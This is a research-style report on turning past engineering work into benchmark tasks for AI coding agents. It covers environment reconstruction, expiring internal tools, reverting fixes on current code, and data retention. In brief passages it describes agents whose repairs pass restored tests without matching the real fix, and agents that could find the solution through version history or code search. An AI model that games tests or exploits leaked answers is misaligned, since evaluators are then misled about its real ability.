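If nobody kept an image, working out the installation steps can take a person hours for each project. Several research groups now give this job to a language model that runs commands in a container and reads the error messages. Repo2Run runs one command at a time and saves copies of the container so that it can undo a command that fails. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *HerAgent* that Repo2Run succeeds on 86.0% of Python repositories with this loop, against 22.1% when the model gets a single attempt. Microsoft's RepoLaunch also automates the setup and manages the project's tests.

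Undoing the last command often doesn't help, because the mistake may have been made much earlier. Li and colleagues give the example of DataHub, a project with parts in Java, Python and JavaScript. The model installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the installation succeeded. Several commands later the web interface failed to start, because it needed an old hashing method that Node 17's security library had dropped. Undoing the last command left the wrong version of Node in place, and starting again would have thrown away the parts that worked.

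Their program, HerAgent, groups the commands into blocks, such as system packages, the language runtime and the project's dependencies. It proceeds as follows:

1. The model reads the repository and writes a script for each block, with a small check that shows whether the block worked.
2. HerAgent runs the blocks in order and saves a copy of the container after each successful check.
3. When a block fails, the model tries a repair, adds it to the block's script and reruns the block from the last good copy.
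4. If the repairs do not work, the model names an earlier block as the likely cause, and HerAgent goes back to the copy before that block.
5. At the end, HerAgent runs all the scripts again in a clean container and accepts the result only if this succeeds.

Li and colleagues compared HerAgent with older programs on four benchmarks. The table's third and fourth columns give results for the older program and HerAgent using the same model, and the last two columns give HerAgent's results with the stronger GPT-5.4.

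| Benchmark | What counts as success | Older program | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | Model fees per repository, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench, 50 repositories | The tests run with the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips | ExecutionAgent, 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | $0.18 |
| Repo2Run-Bench, 420 repositories | The container can run the tests or at least list them | Repo2Run, 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% | $0.21 |
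| SetupBench, 54 repositories | A command supplied by the benchmark reports success | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% | $0.30 |
| Installamatic-Bench, 40 repositories | At least one test passes | Installamatic, 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% | $0.45 |

HerAgent's percentages count a repository as solved if any of three attempts worked. On Repo2Run-Bench, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three attempts on only 61% of the repositories. This inconsistency matters little to an evaluator, who needs one working environment and can then store its image. The success criteria matter more, because most tests may still fail in a container where the test program can list them. So 94% is not the share of repositories ready for use as tasks.

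The final rerun in a clean container proved important. When Li and colleagues let the model repair its container without writing the repairs back into the scripts, success on SetupBench fell from 90.7% to 25.9%. Many of the repaired containers worked, but their scripts could not rebuild them. A clean rerun cannot show that the scripts will still work next year, however, because it happens in the same session and uses the same package versions.

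The four criteria also don't require these programs to install the versions that the engineer used. When HerAgent was setting up the database Apache Cassandra, a component that the project installed from source failed, so HerAgent installed a published release of it instead. This is sensible if the aim is a running database, but it could remove the bug from a restored work item. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the model a package index that stops at the date of the task, so that the versions it picks at least existed then.

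The failures resemble those of the old Java commits. Li and colleagues examined 904 failed attempts and attributed 63% of them to missing or conflicting packages. They warn that their benchmarks may not represent projects that need private credentials, accelerators or complicated distributed systems. Many work items at an AI company need at least one of these.

Estimates of the cost per environment range from cents to about $20. *Change2Task* reports that the daVinci-Env project spent roughly $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. HerAgent's figures include only model fees, so they are not directly comparable with daVinci-Env's. Backing out a change from current code avoids much of the setup because many tasks can share one working environment. In the *Change2Task* experiments, this cut setup time by 58% and storage by 71%, but total spending by only 11%.

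### Performance tasks and compiled code

Tasks that ask the engineer to make code faster are unusually sensitive to how the evaluator installs the project. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 957 such tasks from 70 scientific Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request in which an expert sped something up, and includes on average about 265 small timing programs that the project's developers maintain. The model edits the code from before the expert's change, and the benchmark compares its speed gain with the expert's.

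Much of the speed of these projects comes from code written in C, C++, Fortran or Cython, which must be compiled. The easy way to install such a project is to download a wheel, a package whose compiled parts the developers have already built. But wheels are built from published releases, and the task usually starts from a commit between releases. With a wheel installed, the timing programs would measure the release instead of that commit. If the model rewrote a slow C function, Python would still load the old compiled version, so the timing would not change. Sehgal and colleagues therefore build each project from source at the exact commit and install it so that edits take effect.

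On the 108 tasks that the researchers used to compare models, the experts' changes made the code about 10% faster on average, and the models' changes made it between 3% and 10% faster. A different compiler, or the same compiler with another optimisation setting, can easily shift running times by as much. Comparing the old and new code on the same machine removes most of this effect, but not all. If the expert's change helped because an older compiler handled a certain loop badly, a newer compiler may already handle it well, leaving no speedup to find.

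Sehgal and colleagues also built the projects with a program in which a language model corrects its build script from error messages. Before writing a new script, the program tries scripts that worked for other commits of the same project, starting with the closest in time, because build steps rarely change much between neighbouring commits. A company could do the same with its own history. A script counts as working if the project can be imported and both its timing programs and its tests run. The program produced containers for 1,232 of 3,181 pull requests (39%) before the researchers stopped it for lack of resources, so that rate is a lower bound. They paid $446 in fees for an outside model, about 36 cents per container, not counting the cost of running a second model on their own machines.

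They then timed the old and new code repeatedly and discarded tasks where the expert's change no longer gave a statistically significant improvement, which left the 957 tasks. An evaluator can use the same check on any performance work item. If the engineer's own repair no longer speeds up the restored code, the restored environment differs from the original in a way that affects performance.

The researchers fixed the package versions after a build had succeeded, which keeps the environment constant from then on. One remaining weakness is that these versions may differ from the ones the expert had when the pull request was written. A faster NumPy, for example, could shrink or enlarge the gain.

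### What an image cannot hold

A container has its own files but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, processes and devices. An image from 2019 therefore runs on whatever kernel the evaluator's machine has in 2026, and this sometimes causes old programs to fail. Early releases of Java 8, for example, cannot read memory limits in the form that newer Linux systems use. A program running on one of these releases sets its memory use according to the whole machine's memory, far exceeds its container's limit, and the kernel stops it. The evaluator could easily mistake the crash for a bug in the old job.

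The image also doesn't include the options used to start the container. Docker gives each container 64 MB of shared memory by default, which is often too little for PyTorch, because PyTorch uses shared memory to pass data from reading processes to the training program. The engineer's cluster probably set a higher limit for every job. A model that tries to reproduce the slow data loader under Docker's default may see the loader crash instead, and spend its time on a problem that the engineer never had. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the start options along with the image.

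Code that runs on accelerators also depends on a driver, the program through which the kernel controls the chips. An image can contain CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips, but the driver belongs to the host machine, and Nvidia's container tools expose the host's driver files to the container when it starts. A newer driver generally runs programs built with an older CUDA, so an old image usually works on an updated machine, but an old driver often cannot run programs built with a newer CUDA. An old image can also fail on a newer chip, because its build of PyTorch may contain no machine code for that chip.

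A virtual machine image solves part of the problem because it includes its own kernel. If the host gives the virtual machine direct control of an accelerator, the image can include the old driver as well. That driver only supports chips that Nvidia had released or was about to release when it wrote the driver, so the evaluator also needs a chip from the right period.

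## Internal libraries and tools that cannot be rolled back

A saved container image keeps the programs that ran on an engineer's own machine, but at a large company much of what she uses runs elsewhere. Her code search tool, for instance, may be a small program that sends queries to a service on company servers. Restoring the image brings back the old version of the program, but the service still searches the newest code.

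### The "time travel" problem

Jha and colleagues describe a "time travel" problem at Meta, in which some tools expire much sooner than others. The table lists the expiry periods they give and the likely effect on a model working on an old commit.

| What an engineer at Meta relies on | How far back it goes | Likely effect on an old task |
|---|---|---|
| Code search, semantic indexing and file navigation | A limited period, because the services index the latest code | Search returns files that have since moved or changed, possibly with the fix in them |
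| Command-line tools and compilers | Typically 30 to 365 days, then they expire automatically | The old code has to build with a newer compiler |
| Precomputed indices of the whole repository, for the build system and type checkers | Days to weeks | The build may fail, because today's tools cannot always regenerate an index for old code |
| Logs and failure records from automatic tests | A short time | A request to repair a failed test run arrives without the log |
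| Permission to run old code against services close to production | Depends on company policy | The evaluator may have a working build that she is not allowed to run |

The shortest of these retention periods limits how long past work can be rerun. Three weeks after a fix, the compiler the engineer used probably still exists, but the index the build system needs may have expired.

A search service that indexes code from the wrong date can do more harm than no search at all. Suppose a model searches for the data loader's restart function in a repository restored to March. The service returns today's version, which already includes the repair, from a file that was renamed in May. The model can copy the repair. If it tries to open the file instead, it gets an error that the engineer never saw.

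Saving copies in time could prevent part of this. A compiler is easy to copy before it expires. An index of the whole repository is probably much larger, and the evaluator would need a separate one for each date when a work item starts. To restore search, the evaluator would need a second copy of the service running on old code, and the service's team would have to support that copy.

### Versioned packages and libraries at head

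How hard it is for an evaluator to roll back internal libraries depends partly on how the company shares them. Some companies publish each library as a versioned package on a private server. If the data-loader project needs version 3.2 of the storage library, the evaluator can install it as she would an old release of NumPy, provided nobody has deleted it. Open-source projects share code in the same way, and rolling back their libraries is laborious but often possible.

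In a monorepo, libraries often have no version numbers. The build system compiles each program with the library code at "head", the newest state of the main line. If the storage team changes its library, the data loader picks up the change at its next build. An old commit therefore contains the storage library as it was when the engineer worked on the loader, and the evaluator needs no lockfile to match the library to the loader. But the commit contains only the library's source code, so the evaluator also needs the compiler and repository index from the same period, both of which expire. A package server usually holds libraries already compiled, so an old compiler matters only for the project's own code.

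Neither arrangement restores the services that the libraries call. Version 3.2 of the storage library sends requests in the format used when it was released, and the current storage service may reject them.

### How Google went back

Google also keeps its main codebase in a monorepo, and its researchers did manage to restore old states of it. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, collected 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of them. Automatic tools had reported the other 100: half were errors such as invalid memory access, and half were tests that fail only when they run in a certain order. The researchers then had an agent named Passerine try to repair the bugs. Their evaluation program handles each bug as follows:

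1. It checks out the repository as it stood before the engineers' fix.
2. It runs the tests that reveal the bug, copying in test files from the fix where necessary, to confirm that the bug appears.
3. It returns the repository to a state that contains only what existed before the fix.
4. It lets the agent work, and limits code search to commits from before the fix.
5. It copies the test files back in and runs them on the agent's version of the code.

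The limit on code search solves one of Meta's main difficulties.

The third step matters because a test that reveals a bug also helps to repair it. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 23 bugs reported by people, for which a second agent had written fail-to-pass tests. Passerine found a passing repair for 17 of the bugs with the tests and 13 without them. The researchers treat this gain as an upper bound because they had used the real fixes to pick out the working tests. Even so, leaving the tests in place could raise a model's score considerably.

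The method worked on fairly recent, fairly simple bugs. The engineers' fixes dated from 26 June to 30 August 2024, and the paper appeared in January 2025. Rondon and colleagues left out fixes of 150 lines or more, changes to hard-to-test files such as configuration files, and human-reported bugs linked to Google's platform for long-running integration tests. The slow data loader would probably not have qualified. They also dropped any bug whose tests did not fail before the fix and pass after it, but do not report how many bugs they lost because the old environment no longer worked.

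Cheng and colleagues had 80 human-reported bugs in their set. About half a year later, when Rondon and colleagues reported results on an otherwise identical set, unrelated changes to Google's infrastructure had made the tests for two of the 80 impossible to run. This small loss is a poor basis for predicting future losses, because a single change to the program that runs the tests could disable many old tasks at once.

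Passerine ran 20 times on each bug, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. It produced at least one repair that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of the human-reported ones. The researchers read the repairs and judged that 43% of the machine-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones had a repair equivalent to the engineers' fix. The gap between passing and equivalent repairs was widest for the order-dependent tests, where 68% of bugs had a passing repair and only 24% had an equivalent one. The restored test checked just one failing order, so a repair could pass while the tests still depended on their order.

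The researchers also replaced the engineer's usual tools with five commands: view a file, search the code, edit, run tests and finish. When a bug report described a memory error, Passerine often began with a command it did not have, though it recovered at the next step. It also tried and failed to open documents linked in bug reports.

### Undoing the change on today's code

An evaluator who can't restore the old version can instead undo the engineer's change in the current code. For a single commit, `git revert` does this by applying the reverse of the commit's changes. In the data-loader example, this puts the restart fault back into the current loader.

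Backing out the engineer's repair fails most obviously when somebody has since edited the same lines. Git then reports a conflict, and a person or program has to decide what the old behaviour would look like in the new code. Less obviously, the reversal can apply without a conflict but break something else. Suppose the repair added a function named `resume_position`, and a colleague later called it from another file. After the reversal, that file no longer compiles, and the error message includes the name of the missing function, which gives the model a strong hint that the engineer never had.

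The fault may also fail to return. If the storage library now handles crowded reads well, the reverted loader runs at full speed and the model has nothing to diagnose. The tests can also become outdated. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), which chains past changes into longer exercises, explains that a later commit may deliberately change behaviour that an earlier change's tests check. *Change2Task* checks for outdated tests by requiring an old change's tests to pass on current code.

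### REAP's procedure

REAP (Jha et al.) links each session with Meta's coding assistant to the resulting code change, using the assistant's log of which suggestions the developer kept. It includes a change only if the developer's colleagues approved it, it reached the main line, and it came from a single conversation in which the developer made one request with no follow-up. It uses the developer's own words as the prompt.

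The pipeline then filters the candidates and leaves the expensive steps until last:

1. A language model sorts each request into one of 17 kinds of task. REAP discards the kinds that tests cannot judge, such as explanations of code and changes to documentation.
2. It discards requests that refer to the finished change by its number, and automatic messages that no developer typed.
3. It backs the change out of the current code and discards the task if there is a conflict.
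4. A build service suggests tests that the change probably affects, and a second language model reads each one and removes those with no real connection to the change.
5. REAP runs the remaining tests three times on the backed-out code and keeps those that fail on the third run.

Only the third run counts because the first two often fail while the test machines are still starting up. REAP considers only tests that last passed on the main line, which still contains the fix, and does not run them again with the fix in place.

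The model keeps its access to Meta's version control system because blocking it would break tools that the model needs for ordinary work. If a request asks the model to repair a test failure on change D123, it can look up D123 and read the solution, so the researchers discard requests that mention the change's number.

The two language-model filters make about as many mistakes as people do. On 100 requests, the first filter agreed with the researchers' joint judgement in 87 cases, whereas the two researchers agreed with each other in 85 before discussing their answers. Ten of the 13 errors discarded a usable task, which shrinks the benchmark but doesn't corrupt it. The test filter agreed with the joint judgement on 43 of 50 pairs of changes and tests. It tends to discard certain kinds of work, such as the removal of unused code, where it kept only about 60% of the tasks an earlier version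 of the pipeline found.

The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. The median change is 39 lines long and has one fail-to-pass test. The mean length is 698 lines because a few changes written largely by agents are very long, the longest at 77,879 lines.

Meta periodically rebuilds Harvest from recent conversations because engineers edit more of the lines that past changes touched each week, so more of those changes conflict with the current code. Rebuilding also keeps the tasks newer than the models' training data. However, a score from January and a score from June then come from different sets of tasks, so a company that wants to track progress has to rerun the old model on the new set or compare only the tasks that appear in both.

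Harvest's solve rates, the highest of which was 58.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measure how well models handle recent, testable requests in Meta's current code. They help Meta choose a model for its developers today, but are less useful to a safety team that has to judge whether a new model has crossed a threshold the team set a year ago.

### The undone change stays in the history

Backing out a fix makes it harder to hide the answer from the model. When an evaluator starts from an old commit, she can remove the fix by deleting all later history from the repository. After a backout, the fix is an ancestor of the starting commit, so a copy that keeps the earlier history also keeps the fix. If she commits the reversal, that commit's diff is the solution with its added and removed lines swapped. If she leaves the reversal uncommitted, `git diff` prints the same thing. Jha and colleagues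 warn that a tool for viewing local changes could expose the solution this way.

*EA-Graph* (2026) describes an experiment on whether coding agents can tell which of their earlier findings an update has made obsolete. In an early round, agents compared the new code with the previous commit in 19 of 24 sessions, and all the setups tested gave similar results.

In an ordinary Git repository, the evaluator can keep the history up to just before the fix, then add a single commit that brings the code up to today's version with the fix removed. The model can then read the older history without seeing the fix. This does not help if the model can query a central version control service, as at Meta. REAP's filter covers requests that name the change, but a model could still find the fix near the top of a list of recent changes to the data loader's main file.

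### Change2Task's three ways of undoing a change

The Microsoft Research team behind *Change2Task* tried to recover the changes that a simple reversal cannot handle. The team took merged pull requests from open-source projects and, for each project, chose a newer version of the code that builds and passes its tests. It then removed the effect of the old pull request from the newer version, by one of three methods:

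- **Level 1, patch reversal.** A program reverses the original change. This produced 95 of the final 900 tasks.
- **Level 2, code mapping.** If the reversal fails, the program looks in the newer file for the block of code that the pull request introduced, ignoring differences in indentation. If it finds exactly one match, it puts the older block in its place. This produced 190 tasks.
- **Level 3, agent reconstruction.** If there is no unique match, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.8) rewrites the newer code so that the old problem returns. It gets up to four attempts, with a report on what went wrong after each. This produced 615 tasks.

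One Level 3 task comes from Towncrier, a program that assembles release notes from small text files. An old pull request let users file each note under a named section. Developers later reorganised the same code and added an option for sub-issues, so the old patch could no longer be reversed. Checking out the old commit would have removed the sub-issue option too. The agent removed only the section feature, changing 121 lines in two files, compared with 160 lines in four files for the original change.

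The team accepted a task only if its tests gave the right results in three states of the code:

| Tests | Newer code | After removing the old change | After putting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tests, which check the removed behaviour | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Regression tests, which check nearby behaviour | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The regression tests guard against broken builds, because a reversal that damages other code should make some of them fail in the middle column. The right-hand column checks that the task has a solution. After a clean reversal this check nearly always passes, since restoring the change gives back the newer code. It is more informative when a model has written the repair separately.

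Further checks compared each task with the original pull request. The repair had to change 0.5 to 2.5 times as many lines as the original, to exclude tasks that had become trivial or spread across the project. Two other language models judged whether the task still had the same purpose. Both models accepted 834 of 912 candidates, and people reviewed the other 78 and kept 66. In a separate sample of 150 unfinished candidates, both models accepted 139 and two software engineers accepted 133, so the models were slightly more lenient.

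The team recovered 900 of 1,130 eligible changes (79.6%), or about half of the 1,783 records it started with. It had already excluded records with too little evidence, no runnable newer version or no matching behaviour in the newer code.

On 621 bug fixes, plain reversal recovered 81 (13%), SWE-smith's earlier single-prompt method recovered 387, and the full procedure recovered 500. Plain reversal's low recovery rate helps explain why Meta keeps renewing Harvest. REAP relies on plain reversal, so it needs changes recent enough for reversal to work, and public benchmark tasks are often years old.

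Sharing one newer version among several tasks reduced setup from 3.6 to 1.5 hours per task. But model fees and other automation costs roughly doubled, from $567 to $1,183 over the 900 tasks, offsetting most of the team's savings on computing and storage. The saving also depends on having several tasks per project, and the 100 tasks about replacing an outdated programming interface each needed a separate version of the code.

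### What the matching solve rates show

The team had taken the 900 tasks from a public benchmark, so each task also existed in its original form at the old commit. Four agents attempted both versions of each task once, giving 3,600 pairs of results. On each version, 1,478 attempts (41.1%) succeeded.

| | Solved on newer code | Not solved on newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved on original code** | 1,292 | 186 |
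| **Not solved on original code** | 186 | 1,936 |

The two versions gave the same result in 89.7% of pairs. Unrelated results with a solve rate of 41.1% on each version would still agree in about 52% of pairs, mostly because the agents would fail on both. The observed rate is far higher, so a task on newer code keeps much of what made the original easy or hard.

In the remaining 372 pairs, an agent solved one version and failed on the other. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation, since agents often solve a task in one run and fail in the next. Comparing two runs on the same version would show how many. If those runs agreed about 90% of the time, moving the task to newer code would add almost no variation. If they agreed 98% of the time, most of the 372 differences would come from the move. *Change2Task* reports a second experiment with 200 tasks and three runs per version,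 in which results on the two versions agreed 88.8% of the time, but it does not report how often runs on the same version agreed.

The equal totals also conceal differences between agents. The table adds up the published results by agent program.

| Agent program | Main experiment, original code (of 900) | Main experiment, newer code | Second experiment, original code (of 600) | Second experiment, newer code |
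|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 401 | 397 | 284 | 273 |
| Claude Code | 437 | 449 | 298 | 306 |
| Gemini CLI | 186 | 168 | 108 | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 454 | 464 | 285 | 302 |

Gemini CLI solved about a tenth fewer tasks on the newer code in both experiments, while Claude Code and GitHub Copilot solved slightly more. The same pattern holds within each of the five kinds of task. In all 20 combinations of agent program and task type, the solve rate moved in the same direction in both experiments, although three of the four programs ran a different model the second time. If the shifts were random, about ten would match. Newer code therefore seems to make these tasks a little easier for some agents and harder for others, and the differences happen to cancel in the total. This consistency across different models is surprising, and an outside group should repeat the experiment.

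The shifts are too small to matter for some purposes, such as choosing the best agent, because the four agents ranked in the same order on both versions for every kind of task. They matter more when a company compares an absolute score with a threshold. If the threshold had been set using the original tasks, Gemini CLI's score on the newer versions would understate its ability by two percentage points.

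The experiment is also weak evidence about the tasks that most need backing out. The comparison was possible because each public task came with an old version that somebody had already made to run, and a monorepo whose tools have expired has no such version. Restoring the old version was also a real alternative for these public projects. RepoLaunch, Microsoft's setup program, made 875 of the 1,130 old versions run, almost as many as the 900 that the team recovered on newer code, and both methods failed on only 35 changes. Models may also have seen the public fixes in training, and a remembered fix helps on both versions, which would raise the agreement.

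### A thousand private tasks

The same team applied its method to 11 private repositories and built 1,000 tasks, with no original version to check them against. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.6% of them in at least one of three runs. On a sample of 500, Grok 4.6 solved 12.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one task. Gemini 3.7 Flash had succeeded in 16% of its runs on the public tasks in newer code, though with a different agent program.

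The private tasks may be harder, but the way the team built them could also lower the scores. For 727 of the 1,000 tasks, the model's instructions were a tidied version of the pull request's title. A colleague who knows the project can work from a title such as "Fix restart handling", but a model has to guess which behaviour the hidden tests check. Models also had only 12 turns and 30 minutes per attempt. Level 3, where an agent rewrites the code, supplied 979 of the private tasks, compared with about two thirds of the public ones. The public comparison reports agreement by agent and by type of task, but not by level.

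The scores also differ sharply between the team's two batches of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 27.2% of the first 500 tasks in at least one run, and 2.0% of the second 500. The second batch had 35 fewer test-writing tasks, which the model often solves, but that explains at most 35 of the 126 fewer tasks it solved. Two thirds of the second batch came from one repository, compared with a fifth of the first.

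Passing tests after the repair shows that a task has a solution, but a 2% solve rate could still mean that the instructions leave out something essential. One check is to give a sample of the tasks, with the same one-line instructions, to engineers who know the repository. If they also fail the hidden tests, the instructions are the problem. Another check is to rerun the model with the full pull request description, minus anything that gives away the solution, and see how much the score rises.

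## Data, saved models and experiment records

An engineer who fixes a function can often test the fix with small files in the repository. But machine-learning work depends on files far too large for Git, and companies overwrite or delete them on a schedule, regardless of which work item used them.

### What a machine-learning task uses

The training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. It usually exists in several forms, because a team filters the raw documents and then converts them into the numbers the model takes as input. If the raw documents and the conversion program both survive, the evaluator can regenerate the later forms.

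An evaluation set is a smaller collection of examples used to measure the model, and it should stay out of training. It takes little space to store but is easy to edit, and any edit can change a score even when the model stays the same. In September 2026, less than three weeks after publishing its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI slightly changed five of its alignment tests and added new Astra scores on the changed versions. Someone who later investigates why a score changed between two dates needs both versions of the test to find out how much of the change came from the edit.

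A training job that restarts after a crash needs a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator, and the data loader's position in the dataset. For a model with 70 billion weights, the weights alone take 140 GB at two bytes each, while a checkpoint from a common training algorithm takes about 840 GB, or twelve bytes per weight.

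Teams that are short of storage may therefore keep only the weights of old checkpoints. This would make the data-loader task unusable, because the fault was in how the loader resumed, and the weights do not include its position. Some training software also deletes old checkpoints automatically. PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, keeps one per run by default, so a job that ran for another day has probably replaced the checkpoint it restarted from.

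Metrics are measurements recorded over time, such as the model's error or the share of time that accelerators are idle. Logs are the messages that programs write as they run. Both are small compared with the training set and usually matter more for diagnosing a problem.

### Getting an earlier version back

The simplest method is the immutable copy, a dataset that nobody may change after writing it. Each new version goes into its own folder, and a work item needs only the folder's name. The method fails when the job's settings use a shortcut such as `train/latest` that now leads to a different folder, though the job's log may show which folder it opened. Full copies also take up a lot of storage. A team that saves a full copy of a 2 TB dataset every day fills 730 TB in a year.

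Versioned tables avoid most of that duplication. In Delta Lake, a widely used table format, a program that changes a table writes new data files and leaves the existing ones unchanged. It then adds a log entry listing which files now belong to the table and which no longer do. To read the table as it stood on 3 March, the query program replays the log up to that date and opens only the files that belonged to the table then.

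If a table's rows contain links to images rather than the images themselves, an old version of the table may link to images that somebody has since replaced. The evaluator also has to know which version the job read. The job's start time is a poor guide if the table receives new rows every hour, and a job that crashed and restarted may have read two versions. Logging the table's version number each time a job opens it solves this problem and adds almost no overhead.

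Content hashes help identify data but cannot restore it. A team can commit a list of the files' hashes to Git, and some tools, such as DVC, compute the hashes automatically. If an evaluator later finds a copy of the dataset on a colleague's disk, she can hash its files again and see which, if any, differ from the originals. The hashes don't record the order in which the loader read the files, which can matter when reproducing a training bug.

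### How long old versions last

Most of these systems delete old versions by default. The table lists the default settings of some widely used ones. Administrators can change nearly all of these settings.

| System | What it keeps | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake (data warehouse) | Earlier versions of tables | 1 day, then 7 days in which only Snowflake's staff can recover them |
| BigQuery (data warehouse) | Earlier versions of tables | 7 days, then 7 days of emergency recovery through Google |
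| Apache Iceberg (table format) | Earlier versions of tables | 5 days, once somebody runs the clean-up command |
| Delta Lake (table format) | Data files that no longer belong to the table | 7 days, once somebody runs the clean-up command; the log lasts 30 days |
| Amazon S3 (file storage) | Overwritten or deleted files | None, unless the owner has turned on versioning |
| Apache Kafka (event streams) | Events such as user actions | 7 days |
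| Prometheus (monitoring) | Metrics | 15 days |
| Amazon CloudWatch (monitoring) | Metrics | 15 days by the minute, 63 days by five minutes, 455 days by the hour |
| GitHub Actions (automatic tests) | Test logs and output files | 90 days |
| Kubernetes (cluster management) | Events such as a program failing to start | 1 hour |

The retention period for an old version of a table starts when a new version replaces it. If nobody has changed the table since the task, the current version is still the right one a year later.

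CloudWatch's gradual loss of detail is easy to overlook because the chart for the right week still appears. Accelerators that stood idle for five minutes show up in an hourly average as a dip of about 8%, which an engineer could take for ordinary variation. The fault would have been obvious on the chart the original engineer saw.

These periods are short compared with the time debugging can take. The bugs in OpenAI's debugging test took researchers hours to days to solve, so on Snowflake's default setting, the version of a table that caused such a bug could disappear before anyone found the cause. An evaluator who waits for the fix before saving the data will often be too late, so it is safer to save it when the ticket arrives, even though most tickets will never become test tasks. Saved copies can be small. A BigQuery snapshot, for example, uses extra storage only for data that is later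 changed or deleted in the original table.

### Data that a company may not keep, or may not show

Companies must delete some data even if storing it costs nothing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, in many circumstances, that a company erase their personal data, and it forbids companies to keep such data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. These rules conflict with keeping immutable copies. They also limit how much history versioned tables can keep, because a deleted row remains readable in earlier versions until the clean-up command removes the old files. A company that honours a deletion request must therefore delete part of the data's history.

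A company that replaces names with codes still has a duty to delete personal records if it can link the codes to people. An evaluator can design the copy for deletion, for example by encrypting each person's records with a separate key and destroying that key on request. After each deletion she has to check that the bug still occurs, because the erased record may have triggered it.

Sometimes the data needed to rerun a task was never saved. For example, OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, so it cannot always explain in detail why its monitoring system stopped a conversation. An engineer investigating a wrongly stopped conversation would lack the same data, and so would any model given her task later.

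Licences can also restrict which data a test may use. A company may have licensed a news archive for only one year, or only for training its own models. Tests often include models from other developers, as Meta's did, and these models normally run on their developers' machines, so every file they open leaves the company. A licence can therefore allow one model to read a dataset but not another, and the two models are then scored on different tasks.

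The original engineer may also have had broader access than a company would give a test agent. OpenAI encrypts the saved weights of its Astra models, restricts access to them, and requires monitoring whenever one of these models uses tools. It paused work that did not meet the new rules until the responsible teams had made it compliant. Rerunning a past task that involved loading such weights now requires the same protections, even if the engineer did the original work before the rules existed.

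### Working with less data

If the full dataset is too large, an evaluator can pick tasks that need less data, as OpenAI does in its public research tests. MLE-bench has 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and gives an agent the data and instructions for each one. OpenAI reports results on 30 of them, chosen as the most interesting and diverse of those with under 50 GB of data and under 10 hours of running time. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published AI research from scratch. OpenAI uses ten of its 20 papers, each needing less than 10 GB of external data.

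This keeps the data in each remaining task whole but changes which tasks the test contains. The invented 2 TB dataset is 40 times the first limit and 200 times the second. An evaluator who applied either limit to her company's tickets would drop every fault that appears only at scale.

The alternative is to keep the task and shrink the data. Whether the smaller dataset still triggers the bug depends on the cause. Suppose the cause is a few bad records: the dataset has 500 million records, and *k* of them can each crash the job. A random sample that keeps a fraction *f* of the records misses all the bad ones with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 500 records are bad, a 1% sample misses them all less than 1% of the time. If five are bad, it misses them all 95% of the time, and the model then receives a report of a crash it can't reproduce.

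Sampling removes duplicates shared between datasets faster than it removes individual examples. Suppose 10,000 evaluation examples are also in the training set and inflate the model's score. If 1% of each set is sampled independently, both copies of an example survive only once in 10,000 times. On average, one duplicate is left, so a rerun on the samples would no longer show the inflated score.

Data is skewed when it divides unevenly. For example, one customer may account for a third of all records, and the machine that handles that customer runs out of memory. A random sample keeps the proportion, but the failure disappears because a third of a small dataset fits on one machine. A sample that takes at most 1,000 records per customer removes the skew. Other faults depend on the total number of records. A program that numbers records with a signed 32-bit integer fails after about 2.1 billion,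 so a small sample won't reproduce the failure.

Memory limits are easier to preserve. If the original machines had 200 GB of memory for 2 TB of data, a container with 2 GB of memory for a 20 GB sample keeps the same ratio, so the model still has to read from disk. But the programs' own memory use does not shrink with the data, so they may run out of memory before they open it.

The evaluator could also add the known bad records to the sample by hand. This reproduces the bug, but five bad records are much easier to find among 1,000 than among 500 million. Adding many harmless records that look odd restores some of the difficulty, but makes the task more work to build.

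### Synthetic stand-ins

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the original, avoids the privacy and licence problems. It works well when the fault does not depend on the data's content. The slow data loader, for example, would behave the same with files of random bytes, as long as the number and sizes of the files matched the original. But if the original files were compressed text, the loader spent time decompressing them that it would not spend on random bytes, which do not compress.

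The method is much weaker for other faults, because a generator reproduces only the properties its author thought of, and a bug that took days to find usually comes from one that nobody had thought of. If a training run failed because 40 documents contained an invisible control character, a generator written without knowledge of the fault will not produce that character. If the author knows about the fault and includes the character, the evaluator still can't tell from that whether the rest of the copy is right.

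OpenAI's safety documents contain some indirect evidence that synthetic examples tend to be easier than real ones. They report how well models avoid giving disallowed help with cyberattacks, on both real and synthetic examples. All nine models listed, three from the GPT-5.2 generation and six from later ones, score higher on the synthetic examples. GPT-5.5 Thinking, for instance, scores 0.975 on them and 0.928 on real conversations. The comparison is loose, because in the later document the synthetic examples involve agents using tools while the real ones are chats, and OpenAI may have picked harder real cases. Still, the consistent gap is a good reason not to assume that a score on synthetic data carries over to real data.

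In the Cyber Range test, models attack an imitation computer network. OpenAI says this network has fewer of the details and distractors that build up in a real one through use, which makes the best line of attack easier to find. The same should be true of a folder of invented logs. One compromise is to start from real records and alter them. OpenAI now builds some of its cybersecurity tests from traces of real use and says they are much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones.

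### Diagnosis from saved records

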